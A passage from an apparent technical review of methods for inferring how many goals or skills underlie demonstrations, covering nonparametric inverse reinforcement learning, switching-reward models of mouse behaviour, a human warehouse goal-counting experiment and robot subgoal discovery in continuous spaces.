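With α = 2, the fourth demonstration contains 0.5 new skills on average and has a 39% chance of containing at least one. For the hundredth demonstration, that chance is 2%.

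Within a demonstration, the active skill follows a sticky Markov chain over the chosen subset. If the demonstration has three skills with a prior weight of 1 each and the current skill gets an extra weight of 10, the average probability of continuing with that skill is 11/13, or 85%. Each demonstration draws its own transition probabilities, which suits recordings of different tasks. But unlike the hierarchical Dirichlet process, the model does not learn the order of skills across demonstrations. If pouring always follows moving to the pot in eight recordings, that order is no more probable in a ninth.

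### Why each proposal is expensive

The sampler begins with one skill that covers all the data, and then repeatedly proposes to add, remove, split or merge skills. To propose a second skill, it proceeds as follows:

1. It takes a piece of one trajectory and assigns it to the new skill.
2. It solves an inverse reinforcement learning problem for each of the two skills, using only the steps assigned to each.
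3. It reassigns every step according to how well the two reward functions explain it, then solves both problems again.
4. It compares the new model with the old one and accepts or rejects the change.

One proposal therefore requires solving four inverse reinforcement learning problems. If each takes 50 gradient steps and every step requires planning, the sampler solves 200 planning problems for a change it may reject. Michini and How could solve every planning problem in advance, but that is impossible when a skill can have any reward function. However, allowing any reward function means a skill can be something that no single subgoal state describes, such as reaching a flag while avoiding a swamp.

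Ranchod and colleagues fit the reward functions instead of sampling them, so each new skill already has a reward function suited to its steps. Like Choi and Kim's shortcut for new demonstrators, this probably weakens the penalty on new clusters and increases the number of skills.

### Driving and flying

Ranchod's doctoral thesis, *Skill Discovery from Multiple Related Demonstrators* (2017), reports the experiments in detail. In the first, a simulated car drove on a three-lane highway with a verge on each side. Its three skills were hitting as many cars as possible, keeping right while avoiding collisions, and keeping left while avoiding collisions. In the second, a simulated quadcopter flew down a corridor of hoops, either going through them or avoiding them by flying near the ceiling or near the ground.

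Each experiment used 16 trajectories, and the demonstrator switched skills at random, with a 2% chance per step in the car. Ranchod kept the beta process and the sampler the same for all the segmentation methods and changed only the likelihood. One alternative used subgoal states, and another used linear dynamical systems, which describe movement without any goal. He also fitted a single reward function to everything. The table gives averages over ten runs with trajectories of 500 steps. The rewards and switches are per trajectory:

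| Method | Car: reward | Car: switches | Car: skills | Quadcopter: reward | Quadcopter: switches | Quadcopter: skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 39,093 | 7.1 | 3 | 82,616 | 6.8 | 3 |
| NPBRS | 37,832 | 9.2 | 7.8 | 79,501 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Subgoal states | −5,660 | 45.1 | 3.4 | −30,045 | 89.0 | 2.6 |
| Single reward | −14,453 | 0 | 1 | 139 | 0 | 1 |

NPBRS earned 96–97% of the demonstrator's reward and switched skills only slightly more often than the demonstrator, but it found more than twice the true number of skills. The subgoal method came much closer to the true number but got almost everything else wrong. An accurate count is therefore poor evidence that a method has found the right goals.

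Ranchod attributes the extra skills to the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, where several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The inferred skills usually split a true skill into parts and did not mix different skills. The reward figures come from replaying the inferred skills on the original trajectories, so they do not show whether the skills would work in a new task. The tasks also favoured NPBRS, because "hit as many cars as possible" has no destination. Ranchod warns against concluding that subgoal methods fail on tasks that suit them.

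He then dropped the assumption that the learner knows how the world responds to actions, and estimated those responses from the demonstrations. In the quadcopter task, the estimated model predicted the whole next state correctly only about 47% of the time, yet the reward fell only from 79,488 to 78,235. For continuous states, he replaced the planner with one that looks a limited number of steps ahead. Even with the true model, NPBRS found 12 skills in a boat-steering task that has three, and 15.4 in a simulated robot-arm task that has five. In the arm task, switching to an estimated model cut the reward from 62,314 to 22,112.

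### Making drinks with a robot

In the last experiment, a person used keyboard commands to make drinks with a real robot arm. There were eight demonstrations: three of coffee with sugar, three of hot chocolate and two of mocha. Each command moved one of the arm's seven joints by five degrees, or opened or closed the hand.

NPBRS recovered segments that largely matched the person's labels. The labels treated opening and closing the gripper as separate skills, but NPBRS attached these actions to the movement that followed. It therefore found two skills for each ingredient container, one for approaching it with the gripper open and one for approaching it with the gripper closed.

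Ranchod then let a person use the inferred skills as commands. Making a mocha took 16 commands instead of 336. Making sugar water, which nobody had demonstrated, took 5 instead of 101. The sugar water result is better evidence that the skills are reusable than the replayed trajectories are, even though the drink required only familiar movements.

One of the inferred skills was misleading. When the person moved from the cocoa to the sugar, NPBRS inserted a stretch of "move to coffee", although coffee was not the person's goal at that moment. The sugar was probably too far away for the planner to find any reward there, so the best action under the sugar skill was to do nothing. Using the coffee as a waypoint made the replay work.

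### Fixed numbers again

Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, also let the reward function change within a trajectory. They learned the probabilities of switching at any state, including unvisited states. Neuroscientists have since used switching models to study animals, mostly with a fixed number of goals.

In *Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) describe an animal's reward as a mixture of a few spatial maps whose weights change smoothly over time. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) argue that animals instead switch abruptly between reward functions. Their method, HIQL, uses a hidden Markov model with K reward functions and fits it by expectation-maximisation.

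HIQL is fast because it does not have to search for the reward functions. With β = 1, the softmax rule implies

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = log π(a | s) − log π(b | s)

so the demonstrator's action frequencies determine the differences between Q-values. The rewards then follow from a set of linear equations for each state. Each round estimates the probability of every goal at every step, updates the transition matrix, and solves these equations for each of the K goals.

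Zhu and colleagues applied the method to mice that moved freely in the dark through a labyrinth with 127 locations, one of which had water. They fitted models with one to four goals and chose two using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra parameter. Water-deprived mice first headed for the water and later returned to the entrance. Mice with free access to water explored and then returned.

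In another task, nine mice chose between two spouts, and the spout that gave water changed from time to time. Two and three goals were both reasonable by the criterion, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because they were easier to interpret biologically. The mice chose correctly 86% of the time under one goal, "exploitation", and 64% and 56% under the other two.

Zhu and colleagues defend using a fixed number of reward functions, arguing that researchers can decide how finely to divide an animal's intentions. They also say that Bayesian inference over switching rewards may be intractable even in moderately sized worlds. But they plan to allow an unknown number of reward functions in future work.

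*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SWIRL, a model in which rewards and policies depend on the animal's history. Ke and colleagues report that SWIRL outperformed versions without history on simulated and real animal data. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) instead describes behaviour with motifs whose weights vary over time. The method covers continuous movement, but it can recover rewards only in discrete settings, where the necessary sum over future values is tractable. Discrete switching has also been applied to people. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to study repeated public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pot.

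### Replacing the Markov chain with a network

In a Markov chain, the next goal depends only on the current one. A mouse that drinks until it is full does not fit this assumption well, because how much it has drunk affects when it leaves. SWIRL adds history by including past locations in the state, but the computation required grows quickly with the length of the history. With 127 locations, a history of length two gives 16,129 states.

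*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaced the transition matrix with a recurrent neural network that keeps a running summary of the trajectory. At each step, the network gives a weight to each of K intentions, and an intention's posterior probability is proportional to its weight times the probability of the observed action under its reward function. Given the weights, the steps are independent, so the work for n steps grows as nK, compared with nK² for a Markov chain. Fitting the labyrinth data took about five minutes on a laptop graphics processor.

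The method, PRISM, also scaled to BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings of people controlling robot arms remotely. Sheng and colleagues reduced the camera images to 2,048 states and the movements to 32 actions. With four intentions, PRISM separated, without labels, approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and idling. Fitting took about 12 minutes.

In a small simulated world where repeated obstacles made the agent more likely to give up, PRISM had a slightly lower value error than HIQL. Sheng and colleagues say that PRISM did best under both of the agent's intentions, but their own results show that a single reward function had a lower error for the "goal" intention (2.06, compared with 2.40 for PRISM).

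### Choosing K

PRISM's likelihood on held-out data did not identify a number of intentions. It kept rising with K in both data sets (values closer to zero are better):

| Number of intentions K | Mouse labyrinth | Robot recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

Sheng and colleagues chose K = 3 for the mice, citing a plateau from K = 4, the two known behaviours of seeking water and going home, and the comparison with SWIRL. They chose K = 4 for the robots because larger values produced very short segments that they could not name. In both cases, the choice depended partly on what the researchers could interpret.

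The steady rise may have a technical cause. The network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step. If the score uses the resulting weights, as the model's equations suggest, it partly measures how well PRISM explains an action the network has already received. With one intention per action, the network could always select the intention that matches the action and score almost perfectly without predicting anything. The same concern applies to PRISM's advantage over SWIRL on the labyrinth (−0.65 compared with −0.73).

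PRISM's likelihood does not favour leaving spare intentions unused, so they split the real ones. Setting a high limit on the number of goals is therefore less safe here, although it helped EM when Choi and Kim clustered whole trajectories. The sticky prior and the buffet rule both discourage extra goals, but NPBRS shows that this discouragement can be too weak.

### When a new goal appears

The two groups of mice show how a fixed K can miss a goal. Zhu and colleagues fitted each group separately and found the goals of seeking water and returning in the water-deprived mice, and exploring and returning in the others. A model fitted only to the water-deprived mice and then applied to the others would have labelled every exploratory step as seeking water or returning. The low likelihood of those actions could alert a researcher, who would then have to refit the model with a larger K. The new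 fit could also redraw the boundaries between the old goals.

The buffet rule gives every new demonstration some probability of containing a new skill, so NPBRS can add one without anyone changing K. But it must rerun its sampler, and each added skill requires more inverse reinforcement learning. PRISM also cannot detect a change of goal as it happens, because it needs complete recordings. Sheng and colleagues tried a variant with explicit transition probabilities that could support online use. It fitted about as well, but its reward maps were harder to interpret.

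## How people count other people's goals: the warehouse experiment

In *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2016) asked people how many different errands had produced a set of paths through a warehouse. They compared the answers with those of a Dirichlet process model.

The warehouse is a grid with three delivery points, A, B and C, and nine items in three rows of three. Each delivery has a list of one to three items, at most one from each row. The worker collects them and takes them to the delivery point. The rules also encourage workers to pick up other items, but only if this adds no steps to the trip. A worker with the list [2, 8], for example, may pass item 5 on a shortest route and take it too. An observer who sees the worker collect items 2, 5 and 8 therefore cannot tell which of them were on the list.

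### A list of subgoals for every path

Like Choi and Kim's model, this one assigns whole paths to clusters. Like Michini and How's, it uses subgoals that are single places. For a given delivery point, it describes a set of paths in three steps:

1. The restaurant rule assigns each path to a cluster.
2. Each new cluster draws an item list from the base distribution, which gives every possible list the same probability.
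3. The worker goes to the items on the list in order and then to the delivery point, choosing each step by the softmax rule.

If g₁, g₂ and so on are the stops on the trip, the probability of a path s is

P(s | g) = ∏ₘ ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, gₘ)

where the inner product runs over the steps between one stop and the next. If the path misses an item on the list, the probability is zero. Each step costs 2 points and the delivery earns 100, without discounting. In the experiment with people, Nakahashi and colleagues set β to 6.

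The Gibbs sampler starts with a separate cluster for every path and then follows the usual three steps. It needs the likelihood of a path averaged over all lists, which is normally hard to compute. Here each of a list's three rows holds one of three items or nothing, so there are only 4 × 4 × 4 − 1 = 63 non-empty lists, and the sampler can average over all of them.

### Detours and coincidences

A sideways step in the wrong direction adds two steps to the worker's path, one out and one back, which lowers the score by 4 points. With β = 6, the softmax rule makes such a step about 26 billion times less probable than a step in the right direction. If a worker goes one square out of the way to collect item 5, every step makes sense if item 5 is on the worker's list, but the path is almost impossible otherwise. One such path is enough to infer that item 5 is on the list, unless the detour also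 passes another item.

An item on a shortest route is weaker evidence, but the evidence adds up over several paths. Suppose the workers on a job all make a detour to item 5. From there, the delivery point is two squares up and two to the right, and item 8 is on the square in the middle. A worker who needs only item 5 has no reason to prefer one shortest route over another and passes item 8 half the time. A worker who needs both always passes it. Each path through item 8 is therefore twice as probable under the list [5, 8] as under [5]. If all eight paths on the job pass item 8, the odds are 256 to 1 for [5, 8]. The prior does not favor the shorter list, because the base distribution gives every list a probability of 1/63.

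Suppose that seven of the paths pass item 8 and the eighth does not, so the list [5, 8] cannot explain the eighth path. Either all eight workers had the list [5] and seven of them passed item 8 by coincidence, or seven workers had the list [5, 8] and the other had [5]. The second explanation makes the paths 128 times as probable. But the restaurant rule multiplies its prior probability by α/7, and drawing one particular extra list multiplies it by another 1/63. With α = 0.015, the value Nakahashi and colleagues used, the single list is about 230 times as probable as the two-list explanation. With α = 1, it would be only 3.4 times as probable.

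### Twenty-two jobs

Nakahashi and colleagues recruited 29 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After practising on an example, participants saw 22 jobs, each with eight paths. For each job, they said how many item lists there were and which items were on each. The jobs had one or two lists of one to three items. In some jobs, the worker could collect everything along a shortest route, and in others the worker had to make a detour.

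The researchers compared the model with three alternatives. The Independent model uses the same planning but infers a list from each path separately, without clustering. The Copy model assumes that the worker wanted every item on the path. The Logical Possibility model scores a list by the proportion of paths that contain all its items. The table gives each model's correlation with the participants' answers. It also shows the probability that each model would give to three lists in the example above, where seven of eight paths pass items 5 and 8 and the eighth passes only item 5:

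| Model | Correlation with participants | List [5] | List [5, 8] | List [8] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process | 0.973 | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| Independent | 0.644 | 100% | more than 99.9% | 0% |
| Copy | 0.495 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Logical Possibility | 0.267 | 100% | 88% | 88% |

The Independent model gives [5, 8] a probability close to 1 because it computes the probability that at least one of the paths came from that list. Each of the seven paths is slight evidence for the list, and nothing in the model makes paths more likely to share a list.

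Participants' answers in two of the real jobs followed the same pattern. In one, every path included item 5 and at least one other item, but participants and the Dirichlet process model both inferred the single list [5]. The alternatives added lists that the data did not require. In the other, every path was an efficient route to the delivery point, so no detours revealed the lists. Participants and the model still found the two correct lists, [1] and [3], because the workers passed those items too consistently for it to be a coincidence.

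The model's correlation of 0.973 is high and far above those of the alternatives. It measures how well the model's predictions match the proportion of participants who named each list, pooled over all jobs and lists. With 63 possible lists for each of 22 jobs, there are up to 1,386 points, and most must be lists that participants didn't name and to which the model gave little probability. These points raise the correlation, though they would raise it for the alternatives too. Nakahashi and colleagues do not report separately how often participants gave the right number of lists, so the evidence about counting is indirect. The right number was also always one or two.

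### How much the open-ended prior contributes

With α = 0.015 and eight paths, the restaurant rule gives an expected 1.04 lists. Before any paths are observed, the probability is 96% for one list, 3.7% for two and less than 0.1% for more. A prior that allows any number of goals can therefore still put almost all of its probability on there being only one. Nakahashi and colleagues do not explain why they chose this value of α or report results for others.

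The paths can outweigh the prior. If no item is common to all eight paths, a single list has a likelihood of zero, so the model needs at least two lists whatever the value of α. With such a small α, the model in effect favors the smallest number of lists that explains every path without an extraordinary coincidence. The experiment is good evidence that people do something similar.

The experiment is weaker evidence that people count goals with a Dirichlet process, because none of the alternative models is biased toward a small number of lists. The Dirichlet process model becomes the Independent model as α grows without limit and every path gets its own cluster, so the comparison between 0.973 and 0.644 is between a very small α and an infinite one. This comparison shows that people use each path to interpret the others.

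A finite model could do that too, and the warehouse model is in fact finite. By the definition of the Dirichlet process, a process whose base distribution is uniform over 63 lists is an ordinary Dirichlet distribution over those lists, with parameter α/63 for each. The goal set is fixed, and under the prior a job uses few of the candidates. Nothing in the experiment required the model or the participants to consider a goal outside the set.

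A simpler model would multiply the prior by a fixed penalty for each additional list and treat all the lists on a job as equally common. If the penalty is 0.027 and each of two lists explains four of the eight paths, this model and the restaurant rule both give that grouping a weight of about 1 in 9,300 relative to a single list. If one list explains seven paths and the other explains one, the simpler model's weight is still 1 in 9,300, but the restaurant rule's is 1 in 467. The priors differ by a factor of at most 20, far less than the factor of 26 billion for a single wrong step, so the two models would give nearly the same answers on most jobs. Only jobs with one odd path and no detours could distinguish them, and the difference would hardly affect a pooled correlation.

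Nakahashi and colleagues also acknowledge that the prior bases a list's probability only on how many paths have already used it, whereas a worker with a choice would prefer lists that take fewer steps. They suggest grammar-based priors as one way to build richer goals.

### A simulated helper

The second experiment had no human participants. A simulated Worker made deliveries in the same warehouse, and a simulated Helper tried to fetch one of the items for it. The Helper started at the left side, between the second and third rows, so it could fetch only item 7, 8 or 9. It first learned the item lists for each delivery point from earlier paths. It then watched the Worker set out and calculated the probability that each item was on the Worker's list. It committed to an item once that item's probability passed a threshold, and did nothing if none did. The Worker saw the Helper's choice and replanned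 its trip without that item.

Nakahashi and colleagues tested every combination of items in three kinds of setting. Each delivery point had one list with a single third-row item, one list with one item from the second row and one from the third, or two lists with a single third-row item each. For each set of learned lists, the Helper completed 99 trials, and the researchers repeated the procedure five times. The Worker earned 100 points for a delivery and lost 2 for every step.

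The Helper that used the Dirichlet process model generally earned the Worker a higher score than those that used the alternatives. After observing only a few paths, it did nearly as well as a Helper that knew the true lists. Once it had seen more than two paths, its results also varied less between repetitions, while the other Helpers remained erratic. A Helper that treats each path separately may wrongly add an item to a list because the Worker happened to pass it, and its mistakes depend on which paths it sees.

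The result shows that pooling paths helps when the model's assumptions hold. They nearly held here, because the Worker followed one of a few fixed lists and always took an optimal route, while the Helper assumed a slightly less reliable Worker (β = 2). The simulation did not test whether the Helper could deal with a new list. The formula for its predictions weights each list by the probability that it was behind one of the earlier paths and leaves out the restaurant rule's allowance for a new cluster, so if a Worker had set out with a list the Helper had never inferred, the Helper would have considered only the old ones. The weights also ignore how often Workers used each list, so a list behind seven of eight earlier paths counts no more than one that was certainly behind the eighth.

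### Segmenting behaviour without goals

Nakahashi and colleagues took the Dirichlet process over sequences from Buchsbaum, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring action structure and causal relationships in continuous sequences of human action*. That model divides a stream of small motions into actions, much as a listener divides a stream of syllables into words. Under the restaurant rule, each action is either new or a repeat of an earlier one. The model builds a new action by choosing a length, with short ones more probable, and then choosing its motions at random. The number of different actions is not fixed in advance, but the model contains no goals or planning. It identifies actions by finding motions that keep occurring together.

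The model also learns the effects of actions. Each new action has a small probability of being a cause, and an effect such as a sound usually follows a causal action and rarely follows anything else. A sequence of motions that reliably precedes a sound is therefore more likely to be an action, and a sequence that the model has already classified as an action is more likely to be a cause.

To test whether people can segment behaviour by its statistics alone, Buchsbaum and colleagues used 12 film clips from an earlier study, each showing one motion with a bottle, such as shaking it or looking inside. They combined these into four arbitrary actions of three motions each. Participants watched a 23-minute film in which each action occurred 90 times, then pressed a key during another film whenever they thought a meaningful unit had ended. Of the boundaries they marked, 48% were at the end of an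 action, compared with 33% by chance. Only 21 of the 43 participants were individually better than chance. In an online version, 77% of the positions that unusually many participants marked were correct.

The model did better than people, as its authors expected, since it received a clean list of motions and could remember the whole film. When it strongly favoured short actions, it found the four actions exactly for every value of α between 1 and 50. Over 360 actions, the restaurant rule alone would produce about 6 distinct actions with α = 1 and about 106 with α = 50. The data therefore determined how many actions the model found. With only eight paths through a warehouse, the prior has much more influence.

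Two further experiments show how people combine statistics and causes. In one, all sequences of three different motions were equally common, but a sound always followed one of them. Participants identified that sequence as the cause and judged that its motions went together better than those of other sequences. In the other, the sound followed a sequence that ran from one regular action into the next. Participants rated this sequence as the most likely cause and as coherent as the regular actions. They also thought the regular actions were more likely to cause the sound than other sequences that the sound did not follow. We would not expect this if people treated statistics and causes separately.

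The two models suit different behaviour. A worker who needs item 5 makes different moves from each starting point, so the segmentation model, which learns repeated sequences, would have to learn each route separately. The warehouse model needs only one subgoal because it can compute the route from anywhere. But it would explain little about a person who repeatedly looks into a bottle, feels its side and pokes a finger into it. This comparison rests on argument. Nakahashi and colleagues did not run the segmentation model on their warehouse data, and Buchsbaum and colleagues did not ask participants how many actions there were.

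### Later tests on people

There appears to be no published replication of the warehouse experiment, but later studies have tested parts of the model. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, tested the planning part. An agent on a grid collected coloured shapes to build a product, and it could build the same product in many ways because several identical shapes were available. Participants saw part of the agent's path and rated four candidate products. The average ratings of the 47 valid participants correlated at 0.765 with a model that considers every possible plan, and at 0.916 with a model biased toward plans that are easy to foresee from the steps already taken.

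The full planning model fitted worse when the agent had several shapes left to collect and many plans were still possible. Across the nine tasks, the correlation between its fit and the number of remaining shapes was −0.71. Nakahashi and Yamada designed the tasks to make the two models disagree, so the difference in fit does not show how often full planning fails in ordinary situations. The full planning model also fitted some participants better than the other model did.

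A detour is evidence of a subgoal only to an observer who notices the shorter route. That route is easy to see in the warehouse, which has three rows of items. In a large building, an observer might think a detour was a sensible route and miss the subgoal behind it, while the model would treat the same path as nearly conclusive evidence of one.

Under the restaurant rule, the warehouse model gives a new cluster a probability of 0.2% after eight paths, whether the eight had one list or eight different lists. Navarro and Kemp (2017), in *None of the above*, studied how people decide that an object belongs to a category they have not seen before. They found that people are sensitive to how earlier objects were distributed among categories, and they proposed priors that use this information. If people judge goals the same way, a model with a fixed α leaves out information they use. The warehouse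 experiment offered little chance to test this, because each job had only one or two lists.

Kemp, Jern and Xu, in *Object discovery and identification*, studied a problem closer to counting goals. They asked people to work out how many objects they had seen when the same object might have appeared more than once. Their experiments suggest that people can do this, and that they use prior knowledge to decide whether they have seen an object before. Counting goals is harder because two paths to the same goal may look quite different.

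Most newer experiments on goal inference give participants a fixed set of candidate goals. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) asked 120 participants which of four gems an agent wanted. In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024), participants watched a player of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, and rated their confidence in goal A or goal B. Participants in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) saw someone handle blocks and rated two possible final arrangements. These designs precisely measure how people weigh known goals, but participants cannot report a goal that the experimenter left out.

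*Can you see how I learn* (2025) instead let people describe in their own words what a learning robot was doing. The 816 answers contained 1,105 separate statements, and the researchers grouped those about goals into four kinds. Some were subgoals of the task, such as finding and cleaning the dirt or avoiding damage to the furniture. Others concerned how the robot did the task, such as working more efficiently. In one group, people said that the robot had no goal. The warehouse model could not have produced that answer, because it assumes that every path comes from a list with at least one item.

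## Goals in continuous space: robot demonstrations

The warehouse had 63 possible item lists, so two workers could have exactly the same one. A robot arm can stop anywhere within its range, so two reaches for the same cup almost never end at exactly the same point. When goals are points in continuous space, an observer has to decide how far apart two reaches can end and still have the same goal.

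When a Dirichlet process has a smooth base distribution H, separate draws from H never coincide, so two reaches have the same goal only when the model puts them in the same cluster. Two clusters with goals a tenth of a millimetre apart still count as two goals. The number of clusters therefore depends heavily on how far from its goal the model expects a reach to end, which the Dirichlet process does not specify.

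### One goal or two

Suppose someone reaches twice toward a table one metre long, and the reaches end 1 cm apart. The model assumes that each reach ends at its goal plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and H is uniform along the table. Away from the table's ends, the odds that the reaches share a goal are

(1/α) × L/(2σ√π) × exp(−d²/4σ²)

where L is the length of the table and d is the distance between the endpoints. With α = 1, the restaurant rule alone gives even odds. The endpoints change them as follows:

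| Assumed error σ | Probability of one shared goal |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 4 in a billion |
| 2 mm | 21% |
| 3 mm | 85% |
| 1 cm | 96% |
| 5 cm | 85% |

The two reaches are the same in every row and end 1 cm apart. With σ = 1 mm, a shared goal halfway between them would mean that both reaches missed by five standard deviations, so the model infers two goals. With σ = 1 cm, it infers one. The probability of a shared goal falls again at σ = 5 cm because even reaches to the same goal would then typically end several centimetres apart, so a gap of 1 cm is weaker evidence that the goal is shared.

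A modeller can also put a prior on σ and infer it, but needs more than two reaches to tell one imprecise goal from two precise ones. If twenty reaches end in two tight groups 1 cm apart, the tightness of the groups is evidence that σ is small.

The tolerance is easiest to see in a simplified algorithm, DP-means. Kulis and Jordan showed that the Gibbs sampler for a Dirichlet process mixture of normal distributions turns into this algorithm as the assumed noise shrinks to zero. DP-means minimises the total squared distance of the points from their cluster centres, plus a penalty λ for each cluster. In the example, this total is 0.5 + λ (in square centimetres) with one cluster and 2λ with two, so two goals give the smaller total whenever λ is below 0.5. *Can Co-robots Learn to Teach?* (Maske, Kieson and colleagues, 2016) used DP-means as part of a method for finding the subgoals in expert demonstrations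 of truck loading with a scaled-down excavator. The machine then used what it had learned to instruct 113 novices, and its instructions improved their speed and safety. This result supports the teaching method but not any particular number of subgoals, which would change with λ.

### Drawing a goal that fits

A continuous H also makes new goals hard to find. To open a cluster, a sampler like Choi and Kim's has to draw a goal from H that explains the observation. If the goals that fit span 5% of each of three dimensions, a uniform draw lands among them with probability 0.05³, or one in 8,000. With α = 1 and 169 other steps in the data, the sampler proposes a new cluster only one time in 170, so it needs about 1.4 million attempts on average to find a new goal that fits a given step. The position and orientation of a robot's hand have six dimensions, and if the goals that fit span 5% of each,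 only one draw in 64 million would fit. With a narrower tolerance of 1% in each of three dimensions, one draw in a million fits.

Neal's remedy is to draw several temporary goals from H at each update. The sampler gives each of the m draws a prior weight of α/m, multiplies that weight by the goal's likelihood, and chooses among these and the existing goals. If the observation was alone in its cluster, its current goal replaces one of the draws, which keeps the method exact for any m. With m = 100, about one update in 80 draws a goal that fits the observation. However, each extra draw requires computing another likelihood and possibly solving another planning problem.

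The sampler can also propose goals near where the reach ended. These nearly always fit, but the sampler must correct for proposing them more often than H would. If the proposals hit the target 8,000 times as often as H does, the acceptance probability includes a factor of 1/8,000. A new goal that explains the reach 8,000 times better than the old one is then always accepted, and one that explains it 100 times better is accepted one time in 80. Without the correction, the penalty that a broad H puts on new goals disappears, as it did in Choi and Kim's shortcut for new demonstrators.

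Dividing space into cells makes the list of goals finite again, so the sampler can average over it. The cell size acts as the tolerance, but two reaches that end 1 mm apart on opposite sides of a boundary still have different goals. The number of cells also grows quickly. Michini calculated the number for a two-dimensional model of a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. The model's state consists of two positions, a tilt angle and the rates at which these change. With steps of 1 cm, 1 cm per second and π/16 radians, a square metre of flying space requires more than 10 billion states.

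Many robot systems avoid the search by allowing only states from the demonstration as goals, the restriction that Michini and How introduced.

### A quadrotor and a drifting car

Michini avoided planning altogether in problems where a simple controller was available. His likelihood compares the demonstrated action a with the action c(s, g) that the controller would take to get from state s to subgoal g:

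P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(−β ‖a − c(s, g)‖)

He used a controller that moves straight toward the subgoal and tested it on 1,000 recorded steps of people crossing a busy atrium in Edinburgh. The sampler found subgoals at the four places where most people were going, and one more that he attributed to noisy velocity estimates. Because the controller ignores obstacles, a person who walks around a pillar can seem to have a subgoal beside it.

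In the quadrotor experiment, a person carried a switched-off quadrotor along a path with four corners while cameras recorded its position. In about three seconds, the sampler found a subgoal at each corner. A real quadrotor then flew through the four points. When the person demonstrated a flip, the sampler found two subgoals, one at the bottom of the path and one at the top with the quadrotor upside down.

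Some problems have no ready-made controller, and there the reward function itself needs to change. A reward at a single point is useless in continuous space, since an agent with any noise in its movements never lands exactly on the point. Michini replaced the point with a Gaussian process that has a single training example, the subgoal g with reward r. With the kernel he used, and no noise on that example, the expected reward is a smooth bump,

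R(s) = r × exp(−‖s − g‖² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ is the width of the bump. The candidate subgoals are the demonstrated states, except that the algorithm skips any state within a distance ε of a candidate already on the list. Both ℓ and ε affect which states the model can tell apart.

A second Gaussian process approximates the Q-values, and the softmax rule turns them into action probabilities. Because the actions are also continuous, there is no finite sum to divide by, so Michini divides by the largest term instead:

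P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, a)) / max exp(β Q*(s, b))

The best action scores 1 under every subgoal. If a subgoal is too distant to influence the Q-values, every action scores 1 under it, so a slightly imperfect move toward the true subgoal scores higher under the distant, unrelated subgoal than under the true one. Dividing by an integral over all actions would remove this advantage.

The method still found sensible subgoals for a remote-controlled car. The state was the car's forward and sideways velocity, its rate of turning and its wheel speed, so a subgoal was a way of moving rather than a place. From a 30-second drive, the sampler found six subgoals, which Michini labelled stopping, driving straight, turning left, turning right, drifting left and drifting right. Michini set α to 0.001. At 100 samples a second, the drive had at most 3,000 steps, for which the expected number of clusters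 under the restaurant rule alone is 1.01, so the prior does not explain why there were six. When he added ten more drives of the same kind, the number stayed close to six.

In another test, the driver made right turns of three distinct sizes, and Michini varied the reliability β. The sampler found one subgoal when β was below 10 and about three when β was between 10 and 60. Above 60, it found more because it treated small errors as intentional. Michini used β = 25.

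He also pointed out that the same recording could come from a driver trying to repeat a single turn and doing it badly. One subgoal would then be the right answer, and the value of β at which the sampler starts to find additional subgoals would measure the driver's skill. The recording alone is not enough to distinguish a skilled driver with three goals from an unskilled driver with one. The observer must already know something about the driver, for example from a separate task with a known goal.

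### Subgoals with constraints

A subgoal specifies a destination but not the route to it. To pass a clamp along a bent pipe, a robot also has to keep the clamp centred on the pipe the whole way. BNIRL, Michini and How's model, can imitate such a route only by placing many subgoals along it. *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2019) added constraints that hold during one part of the task.

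Each cluster has a subgoal and may also have a constraint of the form

|f(s) − f̂| ≤ ζ

for each of several features f, such as the distance from the centre line of the pipe. Here f̂ is the feature's average over the steps in the cluster, and ζ is a tolerance that Park and colleagues tuned to match the demonstrations. While the constraint is active, moves into states that violate it have probability zero. To limit the computation, a cluster either applies all the features' constraints or none of them.

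The state space is a graph of sampled positions. The algorithm samples states around a rough path from start to finish, extends the graph until all its parts connect, and finds the route through it that stays closest to the demonstration. Sampling around the path concentrates the states in the narrow spaces where the task happens, which a regular grid with the same number of states would mostly miss.

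The method learned from one demonstration with a straight pipe. Park and colleagues then gave it 100 random starting positions on each of four pipes. The table shows how many attempts succeeded. For the last two methods it gives the results with α = 0.001 and α = 10, which produced different numbers of subgoals:

| Method | Subgoals | Straight | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
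| Hand-designed reward | – | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | – | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| BNIRL | 3 / 17 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Subgoals with constraints | 2 / 8 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 98 | 95 / 98 |

(Park and colleagues also give BNIRL's subgoal counts as 2 and 16 at another point in the paper.)

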